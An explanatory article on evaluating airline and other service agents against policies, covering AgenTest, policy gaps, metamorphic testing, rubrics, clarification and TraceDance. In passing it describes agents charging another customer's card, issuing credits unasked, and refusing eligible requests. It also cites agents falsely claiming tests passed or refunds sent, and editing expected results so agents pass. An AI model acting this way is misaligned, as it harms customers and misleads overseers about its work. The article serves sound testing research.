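AgenTest uses code to check anything that shows up in tool calls or the database, such as the order of two steps or the owner of a booking. An LLM judge handles the rest, such as whether the user really agreed to a change. The judge has to support its verdict with a quotation from the trace, and AgenTest discards the verdict if the quotation isn't in the trace. In the first round, code carried out 85% of the checks.

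Across the airline, retail and telecom agents, AgenTest found 89 faults with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 with Qwen-3.8-Flash. Three existing testing methods together found 26 and 49 with the same models. Each broken rule counts as one fault, however many runs broke it. Quan and colleagues left out the rule against writing to the user while calling a tool, which is the most common violation in AgentPex, because the agents broke it so often regardless of what the test was about.

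With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AgenTest reported violations in 195 runs. The researchers read the traces and confirmed 161, so 34 reports (17%) were false alarms. In the first round, half of the reports (19 of 38) were false alarms.

Unlike AgentPex, AgenTest also lets a language model propose rules from its general knowledge of the business. The researchers judged 81% of these rules correct, compared with 91% of those from the system prompt and all of those from the tool descriptions. About half of the faults with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (45 of 89) and over a third with Qwen-3.8-Flash (44 of 121) were violations of rules that appeared in neither the instructions nor the tool descriptions. In one example, a customer called Alice asks for an extra bag on Bob's booking, and the agent adds it and charges Bob's card. No written rule said that customers may change only their own bookings, but presumably any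 airline would want that rule.

Other proposals were less obvious, and some were wrong, such as a rule to refuse post-office-box addresses. A plausible rule isn't necessarily the company's rule, which was also a problem with AdaT²'s tests, some of which rested on general ideas of good service. The airline in *τ²-Bench* is fictional, so the researchers had nobody to ask. A real airline could keep inferred rules on a separate list until someone responsible for the policy approves them.

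### A rule for the traveller

Suppose the traveller whose mother is in hospital has an insured economy ticket. The table breaks down the rule that would permit cancelling it.

| Part | Content | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The traveller booked an economy ticket more than 24 hours ago | Code, from the booking |
| Given | The airline has not cancelled the flight, and the traveller has flown no part of the trip | Code, from the flight records |
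| Given | The traveller bought travel insurance | Code, from the booking |
| Given | The insurance covers the reason for cancelling | Judgment |
| When | The traveller asks to cancel | Judgment, from the conversation |
| Then | The agent may cancel the booking | Code, from the tool calls |

Most of the rule is easy to check, but the verdict depends on whether the insurance covers a parent's hospital stay. Another clause of the policy grants insured travellers a full refund if they need to cancel "given health or weather reasons", without specifying whose health. An LLM judge would still return a verdict, but it would reflect the judge's own reading of the clause, which may differ from the airline's.

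AgenTest also treats "may" as a permission that creates no duty to act, so an agent that refused an eligible traveller would not break this rule. To catch unjustified refusals, the airline needs another rule that requires the agent to cancel when an eligible traveller asks.

The credit the agent issued is easier to judge. If the flight records show that Friday's flight is on time, code can establish that issuing it broke the policy's rule on compensation. The written policy can therefore show that the agent did the wrong thing without settling what it should have done instead.

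### Where the text runs out

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* audits the airline and retail policies in *τ²-Bench*. Before looking at any traces, the auditor checked whether each clause covers the situation, deals with borderline cases and fits with other clauses, and whether it relies on something unstated. The auditor found 15 gaps in the airline policy and 2 in the retail policy.

Some gaps arise because the policy doesn't address a case. The airline doesn't let customers modify a basic economy flight, but its policy has no rule on cancelling the flight and booking another. Read literally, the policy may allow each of these as a separate action, though in spirit they amount to the modification that the airline forbids.

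Clear rules can also leave gaps when they are combined. τ³-bench's airline policy lets any customer upgrade the cabin, but only customers above basic economy may change their flights. This leaves unclear whether someone with a basic economy ticket may upgrade first and then change the flight. When the benchmark's maintainers revised two tasks that depend on the answer, they allowed the workaround in one and refused it in the other, without changing the policy.

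Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on such gaps. Three models succeeded in 37% of their attempts at these tasks and 51% at the others, but GPT-5 accounted for most of the difference, and seven tasks are a small sample. The gaps affected none of the retail tasks, because the retail tools blocked the disputed actions. For example, after an agent modifies an order, the order's status changes and the tool rejects further changes. A company can therefore make some gaps harmless by building limits into its tools, although no tool can determine from a booking whether a parent's illness counts.

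Policy writers also fail to foresee some cases. The retail policy allows customers to exchange an item for a different option of the same product, such as another colour. A customer whose chair arrives broken wants an identical replacement, which the rule as written doesn't permit.

The documents that AI companies publish about how their models should behave have similar problems, although they are meant to cover far more kinds of request. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for requests on which such documents give poor guidance. They took pairs of values, such as "business effectiveness" and "social equity and justice", from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two. They then collected answers from 12 models.

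For each value in the pair, a model scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores across models, using whichever value gave the larger figure. Of 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced it among most of the models. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often ordinary requests produce disagreement.

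They next tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own published specification. Three models judged each answer by majority vote, and one of them, o3, was also among the five being tested. All five together were judged to break the specification on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, and on 5.1% of requests where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. If five quite different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could satisfy them. In one case, helping the user seemed to conflict with safety rules, while refusing seemed to conflict with the instruction to assume good intentions. But the models may instead have made different mistakes, so a person has to read the cases this method finds.

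The three judges often disagreed about the same answer, and their overall agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.42). For example, one user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, while another rejected it because leaving out established science is itself inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute most such disagreements to different readings of the text rather than oversight. An airline could easily use repeated disagreement among several judges to identify clauses that are good candidates for rewriting.

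### Why not write everything down?

Adding rules to the instructions helps only up to a point. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that each stated 10 of a task's requirements, and measured how well the models met the stated and unstated ones.

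The models reliably met an unstated requirement in 41.1% of cases, where "reliably" means in at least 98% of outputs. They did much better on formatting (70.7%) than on requirements that apply only under certain conditions (22.9%), such as warning about the weather. A rule about a parent's illness is also conditional, so the airline probably shouldn't count on the agent to apply it without being told. When a newer version replaced a model, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones.

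But stating everything also made the models less likely to follow each requirement. They followed a single requirement 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would very likely handle 19 requirements better, but the airline instructions given to AgentPex contain over 100 rules.

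Yang and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the best subset of requirements to include in the prompt. It raised average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by over 40%. The instructions therefore don't have to include every rule the agent is judged by. The airline can keep a complete list of rules for testing and give the agent only those it would otherwise break, provided the airline reruns all the tests after every change of model.

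### Three ways to fill a gap

The airline can ask whoever owns the policy, follow earlier decisions, or let a model work out what the policy's author meant. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison. It distinguishes the written policy from the required policy, which is what the organisation wants. A gap is an action in a given situation that one policy allows and the other forbids. An agent that follows the written policy perfectly can still do the wrong thing in a gap.

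Their system, PolicyBank, keeps notes on how to interpret the policy and revises them after each task. The researchers tested it on 21 variants of airline tasks with gaps, giving it different kinds of feedback. The table shows the results with Gemini 3 Pro.

| Help in interpreting the policy | Success in one attempt | Success in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (no PolicyBank) | 1% | 0% |
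| Pass or fail | 31% | 0% |
| Pass or fail, plus an explanation of the expected behaviour | 74% | 48% |
| A person's exact wording of the missing rule | 90% | 87% |

Without help, the model almost never guessed what the organisation wanted. A verdict alone didn't make its behaviour consistent, because a verdict doesn't show which clause was at fault. Supplying the exact wording worked best, but the researchers played the owner and knew the answer in advance. A real owner may need time to decide, or may never have considered the question.

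The study also illustrates a limit of precedent, which settles one case without showing how far its reason extends. The agent at first refused to let an insured traveller cancel for a reason other than health or weather. After feedback that this was wrong, PolicyBank broadened its note. This solved similar cases, but the agent then wrongly let another traveller cancel for a purely voluntary reason. PolicyBank responded by limiting the exception to unforeseen circumstances. Even the revised note leaves hard cases, since in one of the variants a "change of plans" is an acceptable reason.

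Models that infer the intent themselves also reach different answers. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built 40 return requests around ambiguities in Amazon's real returns policy, such as what makes an item "unused". Four models resolved identical requests differently, and each agreed more with itself than with the others. Extraverted and neurotic simulated customers also got better results than agreeable ones. If the airline let the model interpret the insurance clause, a pushy traveller might get a refund that a polite one wouldn't.

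Two people who marked the plausible outcomes for ten of the requests disagreed substantially, so human judgment doesn't remove the ambiguity. Borkakoty and colleagues point out that organisations have long handled such cases through staff discretion, escalation, audits and precedent. These arrangements establish who answers for a decision, though they don't make the text clearer.

### Who has the authority to decide?

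Two of these studies disagree about an airline task in which the benchmark's expected result lets insured travellers cancel for reasons other than health or weather. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* treats the result as an error because no reading of the policy allows it. Choi and colleagues treat it as the true requirement and the policy as out of date. They acknowledge that a benchmark's maintainers would normally correct the result, but keep it because the mismatch resembles cases where a written policy lags behind practice. Readers cannot tell from the policy or the traces which interpretation is right, and the airline is fictional, so it has no one who could decide.

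At a real airline, the answer depends on who has the authority to make each decision. The traveller can decide whether to cancel but can't widen the refund rules. A supervisor may be able to make an exception for one traveller, and the policy's owner can amend the rule for everyone, within the limits of the law and the airline's contracts. The insurer may make the final decision on whether the mother's hospital stay is covered, because its contract defines what it covers.

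Developers and evaluators usually have none of these powers, but they can easily change a rule by accident. Someone who edits a test's expected result so that the agent passes has in effect amended the policy for every later version. If clerks have accepted parents' illnesses for years, that is good evidence that the airline tolerates the practice, and perhaps that it always intended the clause that way, but it could also be an old, unnoticed mistake. The evaluator should take the clause and a few of these cases to the policy's owner and ask for a sentence that covers them, because a clarified policy also settles tasks not yet written.

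While the question is open, the agent shouldn't settle it silently. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, requires an agent with contradictory instructions to point out the conflict and ask. But the traveller can't resolve a conflict within the airline's policy, so the agent should pass the case to a supervisor. *DiscernBench* (2026), which tests whether agents comply, refuse or escalate appropriately, reserves escalation for requests that need approval or human oversight. A case doesn't qualify just because it is serious, difficult or uncertain, since an agent could then avoid every mistake by handing over every conversation.

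The evaluator can accept any outcome that the text reasonably allows, or report the disputed cases separately. When the owner does decide, the airline should record the new wording and the date. If the airline adopts a new rule in April, an agent that refused the traveller in March under the old clause didn't break it, but the same refusal in May would be a fault.

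## How can one standard cover requests that differ in wording and intent?

Even an airline with a complete and current policy has to apply it to messages that travellers word differently. The traveller in the running example asks, "my mum's in hospital, can I get out of Friday's flight?" Another might ask for the same thing by writing, "my mother has been admitted to hospital, is there any way out of my flight on Friday?" The agent should handle both messages the same way.

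Others will want something different in almost the same words. If one letter changes and the message reads "can I get out on Friday's flight?", the traveller wants a seat on the plane, probably to reach their mother, and cancelling would be about the worst response.

Two travellers can also send the same message and want different things. One who asks to "get out of Friday's flight" may want a refund, while another may only want to know the options. Comparing the wording can't distinguish these requests, so the agent may have to ask what the traveller wants.

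A test that ties one outcome to one type of message will give wrong results in all three situations. The airline can instead use a constant rule for how a traveller's wishes and circumstances determine the outcome, and check that the outcome changes if and only if those wishes or circumstances change.

### Metamorphic testing

T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed a method for such checks in 1998, called metamorphic testing. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, illustrates it with a program that squares numbers. A tester who doesn't know the square of 8,317 still knows that the program must return the same result for −8,317. In general, a metamorphic relation has the form

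*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)),

where *f* is the program. If the inputs are related in one way, the outputs must be related in another. The tester starts with a source input, alters it to make a follow-up input, runs the program on both and compares the results.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, that satisfying a metamorphic relation is a necessary condition for correctness. If two results violate the relation, at least one of them is wrong, though the tester may not be able to tell which. Two results that satisfy it could still both be wrong.

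For the airline, let *B*(*x*) be the state of the booking after the agent has dealt with request *x*. Two useful relations are:

- **Rewording.** If *x*₂ asks for the same thing as *x*₁ in other words and the facts are the same, then *B*(*x*₂) = *B*(*x*₁).
- **Disqualification.** If *x*₁ is a request to cancel from a traveller who qualifies, and *x*₂ adds a fact that rules cancellation out, then *B*(*x*₂) ≠ *B*(*x*₁).

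To test the disqualification relation, the airline could start with an insured traveller who is ill and asks to cancel. It would then add "I've already flown the first leg" to the message and change the flight records to match. The agent should cancel the booking in the original case but not in the changed one.

An agent that refuses everyone satisfies the rewording relation. It fails the disqualification relation, because it leaves both bookings unchanged when the outcomes should differ. But an agent that applied the policy backwards, cancelling only tickets that don't qualify, would satisfy both relations. To catch that agent, the tester has to specify from the policy which of the two bookings should be cancelled. Metamorphic relations let the airline apply a little knowledge of its policy to many requests, but they can't supply that knowledge.

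De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, that the most consistent model did not score highest on quality. They gave seven models 19 science problems, each in several versions, and compared every solution with a reference solution. The most stable model's score barely changed in 79.6% of cases, but it averaged only 0.514. The model with the best average, 0.667, was stable in just 50.7% of cases. The ranking of the models is uncertain because the scores measure how similar two texts are, not whether the answer is right, and there were only 19 problems. However, Rabanser and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents, where smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger, more capable ones.

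### Violations and false alarms

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 relations from earlier papers and tested 36 of them on three models. The models answered questions about a passage, judged whether one sentence follows from another, rated sentiment and identified how two people or things are related. In about 560,000 tests, the models violated the relations 18% of the time on average, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0% to 80%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

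The researchers read more than 900 of the violations and found that 62% were real faults. They sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all violations may differ. Their paper on the testing tool, *LLMORPH* (2026), reports that false alarms made up 0% to 70% of violations, depending on the relation and the task.

Most false alarms arose because the altered input no longer had the intended meaning. For example, one deliberate misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made the question hard to understand. Other false alarms arose when the software compared the outputs, such as when it treated two ways of saying "unknown" as different answers.

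Whether a change preserves the meaning also depends on what the tester measures. Replacing "great" with "superb" leaves a film review positive but may raise a numerical sentiment score. Similarly, "my mum's ill" may be a fair rewording of "my mum's in hospital" unless the insurance covers only hospital stays. *LGMT* (2026), a tool for testing how models reason from rules, alters the rules in formal logic and then translates only the changed statements into English, which should make accidental changes of meaning rarer.

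A bigger limitation is that the relations miss faults. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni could measure this because their data included correct answers. The model's original answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, and in 27% of all tests it was wrong but the relation still held. The relations therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers, presumably because a model that misinterprets a question tends to misinterpret a paraphrase in the same way. In another 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed, usually because the model made a mistake on the altered version, which an ordinary test of the original question would not have found.

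An agent's bookings are easier to compare than texts. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) treats two requests as equivalent if they should leave the database in the same state, whatever tools the agent uses and however it phrases its replies. For a flight booking, code checks that the reservation is confirmed and in the right passenger's name. When the requests contained synonyms, reordered details, irrelevant remarks and corrections, the success rate of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. The test had only 20 tasks, and the drop amounts to 14 more failures in 160 runs.

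Comparing bookings is less useful when the right response doesn't change the booking. If two travellers ask about their options and the agent quotes them different cancellation fees for the same ticket, the rewording relation still holds because both bookings are unchanged. The airline needs another relation for these cases, for instance that the quoted fees must match.

Rabanser and colleagues tested newer models, some from mid-2026, on five rewordings of each task. Sensitivity to wording still differed widely between models, and the latest ones had improved only modestly. Surprisingly, most models coped well when the experimenters made tools fail, but many still had trouble with rewordings. The measure was the success rate on reworded requests divided by the rate on the originals, capped at 1. This can hide changes that cancel out. If an agent gets five of ten requests right in the original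 wording and only the other five right after rewording, the ratio is 1, although every outcome has changed and the rewording relation would flag all ten pairs.

Terragni recommends that teams start with five to ten relations specific to the system and rerun them whenever the model or the instructions change. A sudden rise in the violation rate is a good reason to look at the runs, even if there are many false alarms.

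### One rubric for all requests, or one for each?

Metamorphic relations can expose a conflict between two runs, but an LLM judge that grades a single run needs a rubric. The rubric might be general and cover helpfulness, fluency and safety in every conversation, or it might be specific to one request and cover whether the agent established that this traveller wanted to cancel Friday's flight before changing the booking.

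*ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) describes a system between these extremes. A language model reads the task description and writes a rubric of weighted criteria, five by default, with a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5. For a task that chains several online services, the criteria might include choosing the right service, giving it the right inputs and recovering from errors. An LLM judge then scores each step of a run on each criterion.

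Three people graded a sample of runs from each of three benchmarks. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, AdaRubric's scores correlated at 0.79 with the human scores. A GPT-4 judge without a rubric reached 0.64, and a judge that made as many model calls as AdaRubric but used a general rubric reached 0.68. On the other two benchmarks, AdaRubric's correlations were 0.74 and 0.77.

The 0.79 correlation comes from a version with a filter that rejects runs scoring too low on any one criterion. The filter kept only 61.5% of run pairs. Without it, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.75, which is probably the fairer range to compare with the baselines. The filter is still sensible, because an average can hide a serious fault. A run that scores 5 on four criteria and 1 on "checked that the ticket qualifies" still averages 4.2 if all five are weighted equally.

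AdaRubric writes one rubric per type of task and reuses it. This saves money, but every request to cancel a flight would share the same rubric. AdaRubric's rubrics sometimes left out specialised points that experts included. In a sample of 50 disagreements with human graders, 28% involved unwritten conventions of the field, and airlines have many such conventions.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) generates a rubric for each request. The system searches for similar requests that already have human-written rubrics and shows these to a language model as examples. The main test used health questions for which physicians had written rubrics. An LLM judge scored the same answers with the physicians' rubrics and with the generated ones, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.545. The correlation was 0.426 when the rubrics were generated without examples and 0.466 when the examples were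 chosen at random.

These figures measure how similarly the same judge scores answers under two rubrics, not how far people agree with those scores, and the questions involved no tools, so the figures aren't comparable with AdaRubric's. RubricRAG's rubrics missed 41% of the physicians' criteria by an automatic measure of similarity, down from 56% without examples. They also contained more repetition. One generated rubric rewarded an answer for urging a woman in labour to transfer to a better-equipped hospital and separately penalised an answer that didn't, so a single omission counted twice.

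Dhole also found that specific human-written rubrics helped judges tell good answers from bad ones, whereas general criteria often led to ties because both answers met them. But the bad answers came from a model that had followed criteria for unrelated questions, so a specific rubric would catch them easily. The advantage may be smaller when an agent makes a subtle mistake about a refund.

Specific criteria make scores hard to compare. If the agent meets three of four criteria for one traveller and eight of ten for another, 80% isn't necessarily a better performance than 75%. Scores also depend on who wrote the rubric. In Dhole's experiment, the same answers averaged 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics, 0.41 under RubricRAG's and −0.04 under rubrics that the model wrote without examples (scores can be negative because some criteria deduct points). An airline that switched to another rubric-writing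 model could easily mistake the resulting change in scores for a change in its agent. The model's ability matters too. When Ding used a much smaller model to write the rubrics and grade the runs, AdaRubric's correlation on WebArena fell from 0.79 to 0.68.

The airline can limit these problems by combining the two kinds of rubric. A short general list, with items such as checking identity and making no unauthorised changes, would apply to every conversation and allow comparisons over time. The airline would also write criteria for each request in the test set, based on its policy and the facts of the case. To compare two versions of the agent, it should run both on the same requests and grade them with the same saved rubrics.

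### When should the agent ask?

For the traveller who wants to "get out of" Friday's flight, one of these specific criteria should be that the agent finds out what the traveller wants before changing the booking. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that acting too early on a vague request can lead to irreversible mistakes. But questions also take up the traveller's time.

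A simple calculation shows how to weigh the two. Suppose the agent's best guess about the traveller's wishes is right with probability *p*, acting on a wrong guess costs *L*, and asking costs *c*. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the traveller wants to cancel, a mistaken cancellation would cost $300 to put right, and asking a question causes $2 worth of nuisance. The expected cost of guessing is 0.1 × $300 = $30, which is more than $2, so the agent should ask. For a step like looking up the booking, a wrong guess does almost no harm, so the agent should go ahead. The figures are invented and a real agent's confidence may be badly off, but the calculation explains why an agent may need to ask about a message before one step and not before another.

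To apply the criterion, the airline needs to define what counts as asking. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents with incomplete instructions, counts an agent as asking only if it explicitly requests information, limits, approval or permission that the task requires. The agent gets credit even if nobody answers. Simply stopping doesn't count, and neither do doubts in the agent's private reasoning, searches, rhetorical questions or optional follow-ups unrelated to the task.

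This definition covers whether the agent asked, but not how useful its question was. When an agent asks, *AM-Bench* estimates the outcome from three runs in which the agent had the full request from the start. The estimate in effect assumes that the question recovers all the missing information. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that this is often false. The models they prompted to clarify either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing.

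Li and colleagues therefore train a model to decide when to ask and how to ask at the same time, with a separate reward for each skill. To judge a question, they take a fixed reference model and compare the probability it gives to the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

gain = log P(correct answer | request, reply) − log P(correct answer | request).

If the agent asks "would you like a refund or a later flight?" and the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it asks "could you tell me more?" and the traveller writes "I'm really worried about her", the probability stays at about 0.2, so the gain is close to zero. The method requires the correct answer, so the airline could use it only on past conversations in which the traveller's wishes eventually became clear.

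*LHAW* (2026) measures the value of questions more directly. It removes information from complete tasks and lets the agent question a simulated user that has the full version. The benchmark records how often agents ask, how many questions they ask per run, and how much their performance improves per question. For example, if asking an average of 1.5 questions raised an agent's success rate from 40% to 70%, the gain would be 20 percentage points per question. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), models in these tests differed widely in how they went about asking. The same paper describes another benchmark, HiL-Bench, that penalises agents both for asking too much and for not asking for help when they should.

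*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, points out that extra questions can take users' effort without improving the result, and that the replies can burden the agent with irrelevant information. It also considers whether users can answer. The traveller knows whether they want a refund or a later flight, but may not know their fare class, which the agent can look up.

The airline can test for unnecessary questions with another metamorphic relation. If the traveller adds "I want to cancel and get a refund, not change to another flight" to the vague message, the agent should no longer ask which of the two they want. An agent that always asks would pass when tested with the vague message alone but fail once the traveller adds this sentence.

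Simulated users make these experiments easier than real conversations because they reply promptly and have an answer ready. A real user may not reply for hours, or may not have decided yet. The criterion should therefore also cover what the agent does while it waits, for instance by requiring it to leave the booking unchanged until the user answers.

### Passing more than once

An agent that handles the traveller's message correctly today may mishandle the same message tomorrow. *τ-bench* therefore reports a measure called pass^*k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs of a task. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*,

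pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ.

For *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, this gives 0.9⁵ = 0.59. If five travellers in the same position send the same request, an agent that is right 90% of the time will treat all five correctly in only 59% of cases.

The calculation applies to a single task and can mislead when applied to an average over many. Suppose an agent succeeds every time on nine requests out of ten and never on the tenth. Its average is also 90%, but it passes five runs in a row on 90% of the requests, not 59%. The PolicyBank experiment on gaps in airline policies shows this effect. With explanations of the expected behaviour, 74% of single attempts succeeded. If every task were equally hard, the agent would succeed four times in a row on 0.74⁴ = 30% of them. The actual figure was 48%, presumably because the agent handled some tasks reliably and others not. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails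 on a fixed set of tasks is much easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably. In the example above, the airline could send the tenth kind of request to a clerk.

Five successes in a row are also weak evidence, since the agent that succeeds 90% of the time would produce them more than half the time. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester would need about 300 runs without a failure.

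Random variation affects metamorphic tests too. If an agent cancels the booking in 90% of runs regardless of wording, a tester who ran each wording once would see the rewording relation fail in 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Cho, Ruberto and Terragni checked for this by running every failed test nine more times. In 62% of these tests, the relation failed in at least six of the ten runs, but only 28% failed in all ten.

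The airline should therefore run each wording several times and compare the rates. If the agent handles the original message correctly in 18 of 20 runs and a reworded version correctly in 11 of 20, the wording probably matters. The airline could then define a pass as leaving an ineligible booking unchanged in at least 99 of 100 runs, spread over five wordings. It could also report the result for each wording separately, because a good average can hide a wording that often fails.

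How strict the standard should be depends partly on who checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it acts alone. If a clerk approves every cancellation, a mistake in one run in ten mostly wastes the clerk's time. Without the clerk, one in ten travellers who send that request will get the wrong result.

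## How is a recorded failure turned into a repeatable test?

Suppose the airline's supervisors read the trace of the traveller whose mother is in hospital and decide that the agent should have asked before issuing a credit. The developers then rewrite the agent's instructions or switch to a newer model, and want to know whether the agent would make the same mistake. They can't find out just by resending the traveller's message, because by then Friday's flight has left, the booking already has a credit attached, and no traveller is there to answer the agent's questions.

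### Why developers can't simply replay a trace

A trace records one path through a conversation, and a new agent may leave that path at its first step. If it asks "would you like a refund or a later flight?", the recording contains no answer, because the old agent never asked. The traveller's next recorded message might be "I never said I wanted a credit", which makes no sense if the new agent hasn't issued one. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) describes the same problem with coding agents. A user corrects the recorded agent for committing a change (saving it to the project's history) too early. If a new agent waits, the correction no longer applies.

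The agent's environment changes too. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, call this the "time travel" problem. They build tests from developers' sessions with a coding assistant at Meta, where the code sits in one very large repository. Restoring an old version of the code isn't enough, because the search services the agent relies on index the latest version, and command-line tools expire, sometimes after only 30 days.

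Jha and colleagues start from the current code and undo only the change that the developer eventually accepted. They give a new agent the developer's original request, then run programmed tests that fail without the change and pass with it. As the code develops, they can cleanly undo fewer of the old changes, so they have to keep replacing the tasks. They also removed requests that mentioned the accepted change by its number, because an agent could use the number to look up the answer in the company's records.

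This method needs no LLM judge, but it relies on tests that programmers had already written. The researchers also used only conversations with a single request, so no user had to reply. The airline has no such tests, and its agent's most important step may be asking the user a question. The airline can instead keep the recorded conversation up to the mistake and check only what a new agent does next, or it can recreate the starting situation and let the new agent choose every step itself.

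### From a description to a test

*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang et al., 2026) presents a system from ByteDance that takes the first approach. A developer describes a bad behaviour in ordinary language, such as "issues a credit before the user has agreed to one", and supplies a collection of traces. The system then works in five steps.

1. A strong language model turns the description into a specification. This has four parts: a search program, a criterion for confirming that a trace really shows the behaviour, a rule for where to cut the trace, and a rubric. The system first looks in a catalogue of specifications that people have reviewed, and writes a new one only if none fits.
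2. The search program scans the traces for signs such as error messages or a certain order of tool calls. For the airline, it might look for calls to the credit tool that don't follow a question from the agent. This step is ordinary code and uses no language model.
3. A cheap model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads a condensed version of each match and confirms or rejects it.
4. The system cuts each confirmed trace just before the decision and keeps only the prefix. This includes the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions, the messages and the tool results, but not the old model's private reasoning.
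5. A new model receives the prefix and produces its next turn, which can contain a message, tool calls or both. The system doesn't carry out the tool calls. Three LLM judges score the turn from 0 to 5 against the rubric, and it passes if their mean score is at least 4.

The old agent's turn is evidence of the behaviour, not a reference answer, so quite different responses can pass. Min and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI had already regenerated replies to past conversations before releasing new models. TraceDance adds a way to test for one chosen behaviour.

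The search program saves the cheap model a lot of reading. For each successful request, it narrowed an average of about 128,000 session scans to 706 matches for the model to check, which yielded about 40 tests. In a comparison on three behaviours, Min and colleagues limited each search method to 10 million tokens, the units of text that language models process. TraceDance found an average of 57 sessions with the behaviour, a keyword search found 37, and the cheap model found 17 when it read sessions directly.

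But the program can only find failures that leave a recognisable mark. Of the cases found by direct reading, the search programs recovered all 8 for one behaviour, 31 of 41 for another, and only 42 of 67 for the third, false reassurance about unresolved problems. The program for the third behaviour looked for reassurance after a tool error, so it missed cases in which the user had reported the problem in words. Similarly, the airline could easily find credits issued without any question, but would have more trouble finding those issued after a question that the traveller misunderstood.

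A search program can also misrepresent the behaviour it is meant to find. One request concerned agents that install a software package and use it without adding it to the project's list of dependencies. The first program matched only traces in which the agent edited the list later, so it excluded agents that never corrected the omission. A reviewing model identified the error, and the corrected program matched 32 sessions instead of 3.

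### Where to cut

TraceDance has three kinds of cut, for testing what an agent does, how it responds to a failure, and what it claims about its work.

| Cut | What the prefix includes | Example from TraceDance | Example for the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Everything before the action | The agent takes a destructive action without confirmation | The agent issues a credit before the traveller agrees |
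| Failure | The failure and everything before it | The agent repeats a failed tool call unchanged | The refund tool rejects a request, and the agent sends it again unchanged |
| Claim | The work done and its results | The agent reports that tests passed without a successful result | The agent says a refund is on its way, although the refund tool returned an error |

Cutting the recording in the wrong place spoils the test. If the prefix for the second row left out the tool's error, the new agent would have no failure to respond to. If the prefix for the first row included the old agent's promise to "turn that into a credit for you", the old agent would already have made the decision for the new one. Min and colleagues therefore keep a test only if the old agent's next turn shows the behaviour, the prefix contains enough information to choose well, and the decision is still open.

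One of their real tests uses an action cut and checks whether the agent's next tool call applies a fix listed in the error message it just received. The agent was running a scheduled job to check the prices of three stocks and send an alert if any had moved by more than 3%. Its script needed a Python library, but the installation failed because the system protects that copy of Python. The error message listed several fixes, including a virtual environment, which is a separate place to install libraries. The agent ignored these and tried again with an option that installs the library for one user only, which produced the same error.

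The search program had flagged this trace for the wrong reason. It had picked out the setting "user = true" from the error message but had not matched it to the agent's equivalent "--user" option. The cheap model still confirmed the case, because the agent had applied none of the fixes that would have worked. The search program can therefore be fairly crude, as long as its matches are checked more carefully afterwards.

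The prefix ends with the first error message. Given this prefix, Kimi-K3 created a virtual environment, installed the library there and ran the script. The judges gave it 4, 4 and 5, so it passed. Claude Opus 4.8 checked whether two libraries were already available and listed the contents of a folder. All three judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 itself, gave it 2. Four of the nine models tested passed.

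### What nine models did

Min and colleagues collected 252,557 sessions over six weeks from two agent programs, Claude Code for software development and OpenClaw for general tasks such as messaging and scheduling. They wrote 139 requests to test the system. It rejected all 32 that it should have, for example because they left out a necessary number or didn't describe an agent's behaviour. It met 102 of the other 107. Some of those 102 asked for separate tests of two behaviours, so they produced 107 benchmarks, with 4,125 tests in total.

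Two people independently checked each of 100 sampled tests. In 84 cases, both confirmed that the old agent had shown the requested behaviour. They disagreed on 11, both rejected 4, and both found too little information to judge the remaining one. Both rated the rubric at least 4 out of 5 in 90 cases. A developer using the system should probably still read the tests, since a few will concern something other than the requested behaviour.

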